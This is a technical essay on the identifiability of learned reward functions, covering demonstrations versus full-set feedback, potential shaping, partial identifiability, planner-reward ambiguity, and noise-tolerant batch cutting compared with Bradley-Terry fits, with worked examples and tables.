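Most reward models have continuous parameters, so a finite list of models is only an approximation. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study which infinite classes can be learned when each question has at most $\ell$ correct answers. They compare demonstrations with two richer kinds of feedback. With *full sets*, the learner sees every correct answer to each training question. With *bandit feedback*, it proposes one answer and is told whether that answer is correct.

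Demonstrations can be far weaker than either of these, even with three possible answers. Suppose we know that one of two things is true:

- Answer 1 is correct for every question, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question.
- Answer 1 is always wrong, and 2 and 3 are always correct.

Seeing the full set of correct answers to one question tells the learner whether answer 1 is always correct or always wrong, and so does asking once whether answer 1 is correct. The learner can then give the same answer to every question without ever being wrong. But if the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the learner sees a string of 2s and 3s that looks the same in both cases. If the 2s and 3s follow no pattern, and there is a one in three chance that answer 1 is always wrong, then each of the three answers has a one in three chance of being wrong on a new question. More demonstrations don't lower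 that chance unless one of them is for the same question.

Whether demonstrations are enough depends on how the hypotheses overlap, where a hypothesis assigns to each question its set of correct answers. If an answer is correct under several hypotheses, a demonstrator could show it under any of them. A learner that sees only such answers has to do well under all of those hypotheses, so it needs answers in their intersection. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to $\ell+1$ of its hypotheses are learnable from full sets. In the three-answer example, {1, 2} and {2, 3} have only 2 in common, while {1, 3} and {2, 3} have only 3. The intersections can therefore be any pattern of 2s and 3s, which no learner can learn.

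The number $\ell+1$ comes from the limit of $\ell$ correct answers per question under each hypothesis. Suppose a group of hypotheses has no common answer to some question. Any one hypothesis in the group has at most $\ell$ correct answers, and each of these is rejected by some other hypothesis in the group. That hypothesis, together with one that rejects each of its answers, forms a set of at most $\ell+1$ hypotheses with no common answer.

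### The price of a smaller error

Even when a class is learnable, learning it from demonstrations can take a lot of data. Hanneke and colleagues give a general method for doing so. The number of demonstrations it requires grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$, and they construct classes for which no method does better. Those same classes can be learned from only about $1/\varepsilon$ full sets of correct answers.

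The exponent comes from how little the demonstrations reveal about disagreements between hypotheses. Suppose questions have at most two correct answers, and even the best answer to some question is wrong under 10% of the remaining hypotheses. Draw three of these hypotheses at random. The first allows at most two answers to that question. The second rules out one of them with probability at least 10%, and the third rules out the other with probability at least 10%, so the three have no common answer with probability at least 10% × 10%, or 1%. The method uses demonstrations to limit how often such groups conflict. To guarantee an error of 1%, it must reduce that rate to 1 in 10,000.

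In the hard class for $\ell=2$, each question is a square on an $n$-by-$n$ grid, and the possible answers are 1 and 2. A coin toss for each square picks an answer that is correct and that the demonstrator always shows. The other answer is also correct, unless it is a 1 in one secret column or a 2 in one secret row.

The demonstrations reveal the coin tosses but contain no information about the secret column and row. On a square the learner hasn't seen, either answer has a $1/(2n)$ chance of being wrong, which is 0.5% on a 100-by-100 grid. To halve its average error over the grid, the learner must see half of the 10,000 squares, which takes about 6,900 random demonstrations. With full sets of correct answers, it finds the secret column and row after about 300 examples on average, and from then on it can be wrong on only one square. For a target error half as large, the hard case is a grid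 twice as wide, with four times as many squares to see. With more correct answers, the grid has more dimensions, and the number of demonstrations needed rises faster.

This is consistent with the doubling rule, because the number of demonstrations that rule needs grows as $1/\varepsilon$ only for a fixed finite list, and the hard class is infinite. It contains grids of every size, and a smaller error requires a larger grid with more rewards on it. The 100-by-100 grid has about $2^{212}$ different rewards, since the secret column and row can cross in 10,000 places and the coin tosses matter only on the 199 squares in them. The doubling rule therefore makes at most 212 mistakes on this grid, and at most about 414 on a grid twice as wide. Halving the error thus doubles the number of possible mistakes and halves the share of mistakes we can tolerate, so we need about four times as many demonstrations,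 which matches the growth that Hanneke and colleagues find.

The three-answer example also fits. With $n$ questions, it has $2^n+1$ rewards, so the doubling rule guarantees at most $n$ mistakes, which is no better than memorising the questions one by one. With infinitely many questions, the rule guarantees no limit on the number of mistakes.

The exponent $\ell$ applies to the worst classes, but Hanneke and colleagues give other classes of the same complexity that need only about $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. This matters for language models because an essay question has a huge number of correct answers, so needing $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ demonstrations would be impractical. The logarithmic bound is more useful for such questions if we can keep the list of possible rewards short.

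Another difficulty arises when the set of correct answers varies between occasions, perhaps because different users want different things. Suppose the same question keeps coming up, and demonstrators give answers 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Perhaps 1 and 2 are both correct two thirds of the time, and only 3 is correct otherwise. Then 3 is the worst answer to give. But the pair could equally well be 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and the demonstrations would look the same. Averaged over these three cases, any answer is wrong 4/9 of the time. A learner that knew the pair would be wrong only 1/3 of the time. No number of demonstrations can close this gap of 1/9, but seeing the full set of correct answers on each occasion would quickly reveal the pair.

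### Rules that each give one answer

In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) start from rules that each give a single answer. An answer is acceptable if any rule in an unknown group of these rules gives it. In their example, people label photographs of several objects. One rule names the object nearest the centre, another the largest object and a third the object closest to the camera. All three labels are acceptable, but the learner sees only one of them. An opponent may choose the photographs in any order, and the learner is never told whether its own label was acceptable.

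The ordinary consistent set doesn't work here. Suppose one rule always answers 0, another always answers 1, and the learner sees a 0. It can't discard the rule that answers 1, because both rules may belong to the correct group. Shao and colleagues therefore track groups of rules, and discard a group only when none of its members gives the answer the learner saw.

Shao and colleagues prove that, with $n$ rules, a learner can keep the number of mistakes below a fixed limit however long the sequence is. Their limit, which they call loose, grows exponentially with $n$ and is 637 for ten rules and 616,665 for twenty. The doubling rule gives a much lower limit if we treat each group as a reward that accepts every answer its members give. There are $2^n-1$ groups, so the doubling rule makes at most $n-1$ mistakes, which is 9 for ten rules and 19 for twenty. Shao and colleagues also define a complexity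 measure that gives the worst-case number of mistakes for infinite classes, up to constant factors.

These results require the acceptable answers to be exactly those that some fixed group of rules gives. If we know only that one rule is always acceptable, Shao and colleagues show that a learner may keep making mistakes at a constant rate, even with just two rules. Suppose one rule always answers 0, the other always answers 1, and exactly one of them is acceptable throughout. Each question also has one other acceptable answer, either 2 or 3 at random, and the demonstrator always shows that one. The learner never sees evidence about whether 0 or 1 is acceptable, and it can't predict whether 2 or 3 comes next. Any answer it gives has a one-in-two chance of being wrong, although one of the two rules is never wrong.

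## Rewards that feedback cannot rule out

A learner can keep using a wrong reward forever if the feedback never contradicts it. So it matters how often the feedback contradicts the rewards that would lead to bad behaviour.

### How much feedback it takes

We adapt the simplest case of Liu and Dietterich's theorem from labels to rewards. Suppose the true reward is on a list of $N$ rewards, no feedback ever contradicts it, and we measure regret on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward is bad if acting on it could cause regret above $\varepsilon$. The condition for learning is that each new piece of feedback, drawn independently, contradicts any given bad reward with probability at least $\eta\varepsilon$, for some $\eta > 0$.

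A bad reward then survives $n$ pieces of feedback with probability at most $(1-\eta\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\eta\varepsilon n}$. There are fewer than $N$ bad rewards, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $N e^{-\eta\varepsilon n}$. This is no more than $\delta$ once

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

Six weights with ten possible values each give a million possible rewards. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, about 1,700 pieces of feedback are enough. A thousand times as many rewards would require only about 700 more pieces of feedback.

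The condition is harder to meet for rewards than for labels. A classifier faces the same kind of inputs in use as in training, so if it is often wrong, many training labels can reveal its errors. A policy, however, can lead to situations that people rarely judge. Suppose a reward is wrong only about a situation that appears in one comparison in a million. A policy that maximises this reward may reach that situation every time, so the regret could be large, and the bound rises to about 17 million comparisons.

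### When nothing contradicts a bad reward

Some bad rewards never conflict with the feedback. One is a reward that is the same for everything, and a system that acts on it may do anything. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that more demonstrations can't rule this reward out. Someone who is indifferent to everything could behave like anyone else, so a learner that always recognised indifference would misjudge some people who do care.

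Amin and Singh use the term *representational* unidentifiability for both this and the fact that adding a constant to a reward or doubling it does not change behaviour. They treat it as a matter of units. Rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1 excludes the constant rewards and leaves one representation of each remaining preference.

The problem they call *experimental* unidentifiability is more serious. In their example, an agent in a grid world always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has any reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that grid. If we move the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must have some reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, y must be worth at least 48% as much as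 x.

### Potential shaping

The best-known change that behaviour in one environment can't reveal is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. We choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Take the earlier hall and kitchen, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potential be 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen.

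| Action | True reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to kitchen | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in hall | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stay in kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Leave kitchen | 0 | −10 |

The shaped reward is positive for entering the kitchen, negative for leaving it, and zero for staying there. But under both rewards, someone who starts in the hall gets a total of 9 by walking to the kitchen and staying there, and 8 by never leaving the hall. From the kitchen, every course of action totals 10 less than under the original reward, so their order doesn't change either. Even someone who makes noisy choices behaves the same way under both rewards, because each choice depends only on differences between totals.

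Economists met the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice*, where they infer what people want from sequences of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that one noisy expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential.

Suppose someone locks the kitchen door, so that walking towards it leaves the person in the hall. The person should stay put and earn 0.8 a step. A robot that learned the shaped reward for each action would walk into the door forever, because it learned a reward of 9 for that action.

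One way to get a single answer is to add a convention for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes one such reward, which equals the logarithm of each action's probability. It fits the original behaviour perfectly, but a robot acting on it in the locked hall would just repeat the person's more frequent choice from when the door was open.

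### What unlimited feedback leaves open

*Partial identifiability* means that even unlimited feedback leaves more than one reward possible. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of feedback unchanged, and whether those changes affect the best policy in the same environment.

| Unlimited feedback | Changes it can't detect | Can they alter the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
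| Optimal demonstrations in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions | No |
| Noisy demonstrations in every state | Potential shaping; moving reward between possible outcomes of one action | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state; changes to events that never occur | No |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to impossible events | No |
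| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Rescaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and which ones are zero | Yes, in some environments |

We can learn different amounts about second-best actions from the first two rows. If the reward for staying in the hall were 0 instead of 0.8, an optimal person would still always walk to the kitchen. But someone who chooses between the two actions with $\beta = 1$ and values the future as if all later choices were optimal walks 52% of the time when the reward for staying is 0.8 and 71% of the time when it is 0.

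Error-free comparisons of clips fail for the same reason they did in the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing gambles whose outcomes are whole runs avoids this problem. These comparisons determine the reward except for its scale, shaping with a potential that is equal at every starting state, and rewards for events that never occur.

The "no" answers hold only if the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes produce the same demonstrations as rewards of −499 and 501, since both pairs average 1. If the first outcome's probability rises to 51% in a new environment, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages −9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change at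 all, the average of the learned reward could be any number.

The problem is less serious if the designer limits the size of the reward. With rewards between −10 and 10, the worst pair that averages 1 is −8 and 10, and its average falls only to 0.82. The problem disappears if the reward can't depend on an action's outcome, but shaping still causes trouble then, as in the locked door example.

Comparisons used to train language models have a more basic gap, because they identify differences in reward only for the kinds of pairs that people have compared (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). For other kinds of pairs, the learned reward depends on how the model generalises.

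Feedback does not always need to identify a single reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers. It works out which rewards would produce the same answers, then looks for guarantees that hold for all of them.

### Learning from several environments

Watching a person behind the locked door solves the problem that the door creates for the robot. A person who never errs stays put, which contradicts the shaped reward immediately. With $\beta = 1$, a noisy person stays put 69% of the time under the true reward and 0.03% of the time under the shaped one.

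Amin and Singh ask how many environments a learner needs if it can design them freely. Their method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the person choose, in each pair, which state to stay in. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second series finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds after each answer.

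Finding the best and worst of 100 states takes about 14 experiments, and about six more determine every reward to within 1% of the range. The number of experiments grows as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$. The method assumes that the person never errs. The person must also say what they would do in every state in each experiment, so 20 experiments involve well over a thousand choices.

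Real designers can choose from only a limited selection of environments. Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the one that is guaranteed to remove the most volume from the consistent set. This greedy method needs more than $n$ environments to do nearly as well as the best possible plan with $n$, but only by a logarithmic factor. They tested their methods on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the learner saw only one maze, even the best of 100 random mazes left an average error above 5 for the worst square.

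In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward for each task to the person's unknown, permanent one. For a self-driving car, the known part might be a reward for parking, and the unknown part might be courtesy to other drivers. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can offer a known bonus for staying in each state and see whether the person takes it. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, adjusting the bonuses after each demonstration determines all of them to within 0.01 in seven demonstrations. For an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the number of demonstrations grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ regardless of the number of states, but again each demonstration covers every state.

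More often, the tasks simply arrive. The learner then proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$. With $d$ unknown weights, the learner makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

such mistakes, or about 1,200 for ten weights and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains the true weights and acts on the weights at its centre. When the person corrects it, the correction rules out one side of a plane through the centre, and the learner fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. With ten weights, each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4%. No method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the worst case.

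This bound applies even if the learner never identifies the reward. If the same task keeps arriving, the learner can copy the first correction and make no more mistakes, without learning what to do on any other task. The bound limits only how often the learner makes mistakes, so it can still make one on a new kind of task after years without any.

Amin and colleagues also consider a person who shows only one run instead of a whole policy. They argue that the person should begin where the learner went wrong, because a run from the start might never reach that situation. Single runs are noisy, so the learner has to average a batch of corrections before it cuts the ellipsoid, and the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

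### Two experts with the same reward

The learner may also be unable to choose the environments but have recordings of several people. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study noisy experts who share a reward but act in different environments or have different discount factors. One expert leaves the potential open, which is one free number for each state. Two experts leave twice as many, but their two explanations must agree on the reward of every action in every state. The reward is then known up to an added constant if and only if

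$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $m$ is the number of actions, and $T^i_a$ lists the probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state in expert $i$'s environment. If one expert has an open kitchen door and the other has a locked one, the rank is 3, which is what two states require. So these two experts determine the reward apart from the constant.

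Two people in the same house can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. But the learner has to know both discount factors. It also has to know where actions lead, and small errors in that estimate can change the rank.

Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with a variable that changes independently of what anyone does, such as the weather or (for a small investor) the stock market. A person may love sunshine, but if nothing they do affects the weather, their choices may not reveal it. This is harmless for a system that can't affect the weather either, but it could matter for a system able to influence things that none of its demonstrators could.

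A learned reward may be good enough for a particular new environment even if it is not fully identified. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts also produces the best policy in a third environment. Restricting the reward to a few known features also makes it easier to identify.

### Adding a second kind of feedback

When two kinds of feedback are used together, a reward must be consistent with both, so each kind can rule out rewards that the other can't. In the hall and kitchen example, noisy demonstrations can't distinguish the shaped reward from the true one, but a comparison between two one-step clips can. Staying in the kitchen is better than walking to it under the true reward, but walking is better by 9 points under the shaped reward.

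This works only if people judge a clip by the reward within it. If they judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, the potential cancels out of their judgments too, so the comparison gives no information about shaping. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback from one environment leave similar ambiguity about the reward, and suggest that data from several environments may reduce it further.

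A second kind of feedback can save effort even when it removes no ambiguity in the long run. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use demonstrations to form a rough probability distribution over rewards, then choose comparisons to refine it. They prove that this order is the most efficient, because the learner can adapt its questions to the demonstrations but can't adapt the demonstrations to the answers. In simulations and two studies with a robot arm, their method learned rewards more efficiently than methods that used only one source or reversed the order.

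The two sources may also conflict. The paper cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. If the learner treats both kinds of feedback as strict constraints on one reward, there may be no reward that satisfies them all.

### Is it the reward or the person's mistakes?

All the results so far assume that we know how rewards lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without knowing this. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The learner sees the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

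Any reward fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. Someone who walks to the kitchen and stays there may like the kitchen and plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann give three other kinds of explanation:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they are doing, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
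- The person hates doing exactly what they are doing, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Observing people in more environments doesn't help, because a planner specifies behaviour in every situation. Someone who always does the opposite of what they want will still do so behind a locked door. Asking people what they want doesn't help by itself either, since their answers are also behaviour. In the earlier condition for learning, $\eta$ is zero. Whatever policy a system follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

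Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding one short step to any such program makes it produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But each of the three strange explanations adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Penalising slow programs as well doesn't exclude them.

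Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations people would find reasonable are probably longer. Such explanations would have to specify every bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias and may change their minds when someone reorders the questions. Even if a reasonable explanation were among the shortest, reversing both its planner and its reward would give an explanation of almost the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

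A common objection is that this argument would also rule out relying on simplicity in physics, where it works well, since we could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. The shortest program for human behaviour may combine real goals with real planning, in which case the strange explanations would be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this isn't so, but they haven't proved it. However, physicists mainly need to predict events, while a learner meant to help someone also has to identify which part of the explanation is the goal. All of these explanations predict the same behaviour, and a difference of a few symbols in their length is weak evidence about the goal.

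Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that people's biases can help us learn their rewards if we know what the biases are. Suppose a person loses 6 points by walking to the kitchen and gains either 10 or 20 by being there. A rational person goes in both cases, so their choice doesn't reveal which is true. A person who counts future rewards at half their value goes only if the kitchen is worth 20. A learner that knows about this bias can tell the two cases apart, but if the person stays put, a learner that assumes they are rational will wrongly conclude that the kitchen is worth at most 6. Chan and colleagues find that mistaking a systematic bias for random noise can be worse than not learning from the behaviour at all.

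One way to learn people's biases is to watch them when we already know what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who is serving and wants to win the game. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the player's choices show what they believe each serve will lead to. A learner could then assume that people make similar mistakes when we don't know their goals, but behaviour alone can't confirm this. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

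Another approach is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, playing poker against Bob, calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. We would still have to know that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

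Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs some *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, which observation can't supply. The constraint reading makes one such assumption, that a choice of A over B means $r(A) \ge r(B)$. This is weaker than a full model of human error, and it excludes the reversed reward once the person chooses an option that the true reward ranks strictly higher. It doesn't exclude a constant reward, under which the person wants nothing, so a designer still has to add a margin or something similar.

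## When false or conflicting feedback removes the true reward

So far, the true reward has stayed in the consistent set because no feedback contradicted it. But people misread questions, lose concentration and press the wrong button. If a strict learner treats such an answer as a constraint, it discards the true reward, and no later answer can restore it. This is the main objection to treating feedback as hard constraints.

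### One wrong answer in twenty

If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the true reward survives $n$ comparisons with probability $(1-e)^n$:

| Error rate | 10 comparisons | 50 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | practically zero |

A learner needs more feedback to rule out false rewards, but more feedback also makes it more likely that a wrong answer will rule out the true one. A Bradley-Terry fit is less sensitive to wrong answers, because each one adds a finite penalty that later answers can outweigh.

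An empty set would at least warn the designer, but wrong answers often don't empty the set. In the earlier example, four answers about accuracy and clarity left the directions from 26.6° to 45°. Suppose the person's true direction is 40°, so they would give up three points of accuracy for four of clarity, but they press the wrong button. That leaves 26.6° to 36.9°, which excludes the true direction. A learner that asks only where the remaining rewards disagree can never detect the mistake, because each new question splits the remaining range in two and either answer leaves one of the parts. Later honest answers narrow the range towards 36.9°, making the learner more certain of a wrong direction.

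A learner that picks its questions at random might discover that it has ruled out the true reward, since an honest answer could contradict every remaining reward. But if the reward model has many features or is a large neural network, some reward may fit both the false and the honest answers for a long time.

The damage here is small because 36.9° is close to 40°. Errors on close comparisons tend to do little damage, since a slightly different reward fits the wrong answer. Errors on obvious questions are worse. If the person had made a mistake on the first comparison, implying that accuracy was harmful, a correct answer about clarity would have left a range of 90° to 180°. Further correct answers would have shrunk that range towards 90°, where accuracy has no weight.

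### Turning constraints into votes

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie and colleagues collect comparisons in batches and let each reward fail a few of them. Every answer is a *cut*, which separates the rewards that agree with it from those that don't. For a reward with parameters $\theta$, let $V(\theta)$ be the number of answers in a batch of $N$ that it agrees with. The learner keeps the reward if

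$$V(\theta)\ \ge\ \lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here $\gamma$ is the share of wrong answers that the designer is willing to tolerate (it has nothing to do with the ambiguity degree or the discount factor). With $\gamma=0$, a reward must agree with every answer, which gives the ordinary consistent set. The learner repeats this for each batch and keeps only the rewards that have passed every time.

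The person at 40° gives a batch of three answers, and the starting range is 0° to 90°. The two honest answers together put the direction between 26.6° and 45°. The third answer, the slip, puts it below 36.9°.

| Directions | Votes | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 26.6° | 2 | removed | kept |
| 26.6° to 36.9° | 3 | kept | kept |
| 36.9° to 45° (contains the truth) | 2 | removed | kept |
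| 45° to 90° | 1 | removed | removed |

The guarantee follows from the rule. If at most a share $\gamma$ of the answers in each batch are wrong, the true reward agrees with all the others, so it passes every batch. The learner doesn't need to identify the wrong answers.

But tolerance also makes false rewards harder to remove. The next table shows how the chance of removing a false reward with one batch of ten correct answers depends on how many of the possible questions that reward gets wrong.

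| Share of questions the reward gets wrong | Removed with $\gamma=0$ | Removed with $\gamma=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 30% | 97% | 35% |
| 10% | 65% | 1% |

The choice of questions partly makes up for this. As the learner asks more about pairs that the remaining rewards rank differently, a nearly correct reward mispredicts a larger share of the answers and becomes easier to remove.

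### How many questions the method needs

Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of questions, using a standard argument about learners that choose their own examples. The bound depends on the *VC dimension* $d$, which is the two-label version of the Natarajan dimension and measures how flexible the reward model is, and on the *disagreement coefficient* $\zeta$. Rewards that each differ from the truth on at most a share $\rho$ of pairs may be wrong about different pairs, but the pairs that at least one of them gets wrong make up at most a share $\zeta\rho$ of all pairs.

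A large enough batch, drawn from the pairs still in dispute, leaves only rewards that get at most $1/(2\zeta)$ of the disputed pairs wrong. By the definition of $\zeta$, these rewards can disagree with each other on at most half as many pairs as before. So every batch halves the area of dispute, and seven batches bring the share of wrongly ordered pairs below 1%. Apart from smaller terms, the number of questions needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as

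$$\zeta\,d\,\log\zeta\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the learner didn't choose its questions, the number of questions needed would grow roughly as $d/\varepsilon$. Halving the error would then take twice as much data instead of one more batch.

The proof assumes that answers are error-free and that every surviving reward fits the whole batch. It therefore doesn't cover $\gamma>0$, where Xie and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that more questions are needed. It also requires a batch size proportional to $d$, which is very large for the neural networks they use, while their batches contain ten comparisons. So one theorem covers keeping the true reward when some answers are wrong, and another covers finding it quickly when all answers are correct, but neither guarantees finding it quickly when some are wrong.

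### Batch cutting against Bradley-Terry

The experiments use simulated people whose answers come from a known reward. *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, does the same, because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check what a learner has found. Xie and colleagues cite *B-Pref* (2021) as showing that a 10% error rate can lower performance by up to 20%.

The method keeps a sample of 16 neural networks because no computer can store every network that satisfies the voting rule. It finds them by gradient descent on a smoothed version of the rule, discards any that fail the exact rule, and replaces those with slightly altered copies of the rest. It requests feedback on a pair only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the others. The robot then acts on the average of the networks' rewards.

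The rival method fits three networks with the Bradley-Terry model and chooses questions in a similar way. In each batch, the simulated person answers a fixed share of the questions wrongly, and $\gamma$ equals that share. The table gives the true reward each method earned, averaged over five runs. The last column shows what a planner earns when it knows the true reward.

| Task | Method | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | True reward known |
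|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 | 149 |
| Balance a pole | Bradley-Terry | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 | 149 |
| Walk | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 | 473 |
| Walk | Bradley-Terry | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 | 473 |
| Stand up | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 | 210 |
| Stand up | Bradley-Terry | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 | 210 |

Without errors, the two methods did about equally well. Bradley-Terry was slightly ahead on the pole and behind on the other two tasks, but the gap on standing up was no larger than the variation between runs. In a harder task, a four-legged robot had to rear up on its back legs. Batch cutting scored −44 without errors and −76 with 20% errors, while Bradley-Terry scored −62 and −101. With the true reward known, the score was −31. Batch cutting also did better at turning a cube or a toy bunny in a robot hand.

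When the feedback contains errors, batch cutting does much better than the standard fit, but the test favours it. The designer gave batch cutting the exact error rate, while the fit had no equivalent setting. Batch cutting also used 16 networks and the fit used three. Finally, errors were equally likely on easy and hard questions, whereas under the fit's Bradley-Terry model people rarely get easy questions wrong. The results show that a standard fit performs badly when people click carelessly, but not that every method that treats feedback as noisy does.

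Setting $\gamma$ somewhat too high did little harm. In the walking task with 20% errors, $\gamma=0.3$ worked about as well as the correct value, while $\gamma=0$ caused a large drop in performance. This suggests that a designer who knows the error rate only roughly can choose a value on the high side.

### When errors bunch together

The guarantee requires the number of errors in every batch to stay within a limit. The experiments ensured this by spreading errors evenly, so a 20% error rate meant two wrong answers in each batch of ten. Real errors are less evenly spread. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains at most three errors 88% of the time. With $\gamma=0.3$, which allows three errors per batch, the true reward therefore remains after ten batches only 28% of the time. With $\gamma=0.2$, the setting in the main experiments, the figure is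 2%. The walking task used 120 batches when there were errors. With $\gamma=0.3$ and independent errors, the chance that the true reward remains after all of them would be about one in five million.

Larger batches help a great deal, because the share of errors varies less in a large group. Here is the chance that the true reward survives the same 100 comparisons in batches of different sizes, with independent 20% errors and $\gamma=0.3$:

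| Batch size | Errors tolerated per batch | True reward survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 28% |
| 20 | 6 | 64% |
| 50 | 15 | 94% |
| 100 | 30 | 99% |

The drawback is that the learner can update its questions only after each batch. Xie and colleagues found similar performance with batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but they again kept the share of errors constant, so their test couldn't reveal this advantage of larger batches.

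The learner's choice of questions can also raise the error rate over time. As the remaining rewards become more alike, the options in the pairs they rank differently become closer in reward. A person whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model gets 27% of answers wrong when the gap is one point, 38% at half a point and 48% at a tenth of a point. So a value of $\gamma$ that was safe at the beginning can be too low by the end. The guarantee then no longer applies, though losing the true reward may do little harm because most of the remaining rewards may be close to it by then.

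### Slack, soft penalties and running totals

An older repair adds *slack* to each constraint. For a reward with weights $w$, the learner requires

$$w\cdot\Delta_i\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

and makes the total slack $\sum_i\xi_i$ as small as it can while limiting the size of the weights. Some weights now always satisfy the constraints, and one wrong answer can no longer remove the truth. But the penalty for breaking a constraint grows with the distance, as it does for log loss. The table shows the penalty that one wrong answer imposes on the true reward.

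| Treatment of the answer | Wrong by 1 point | Wrong by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Strict constraint | removal | removal |
| Slack | 2 | 11 |
| Log loss | 1.31 | 10.0 |
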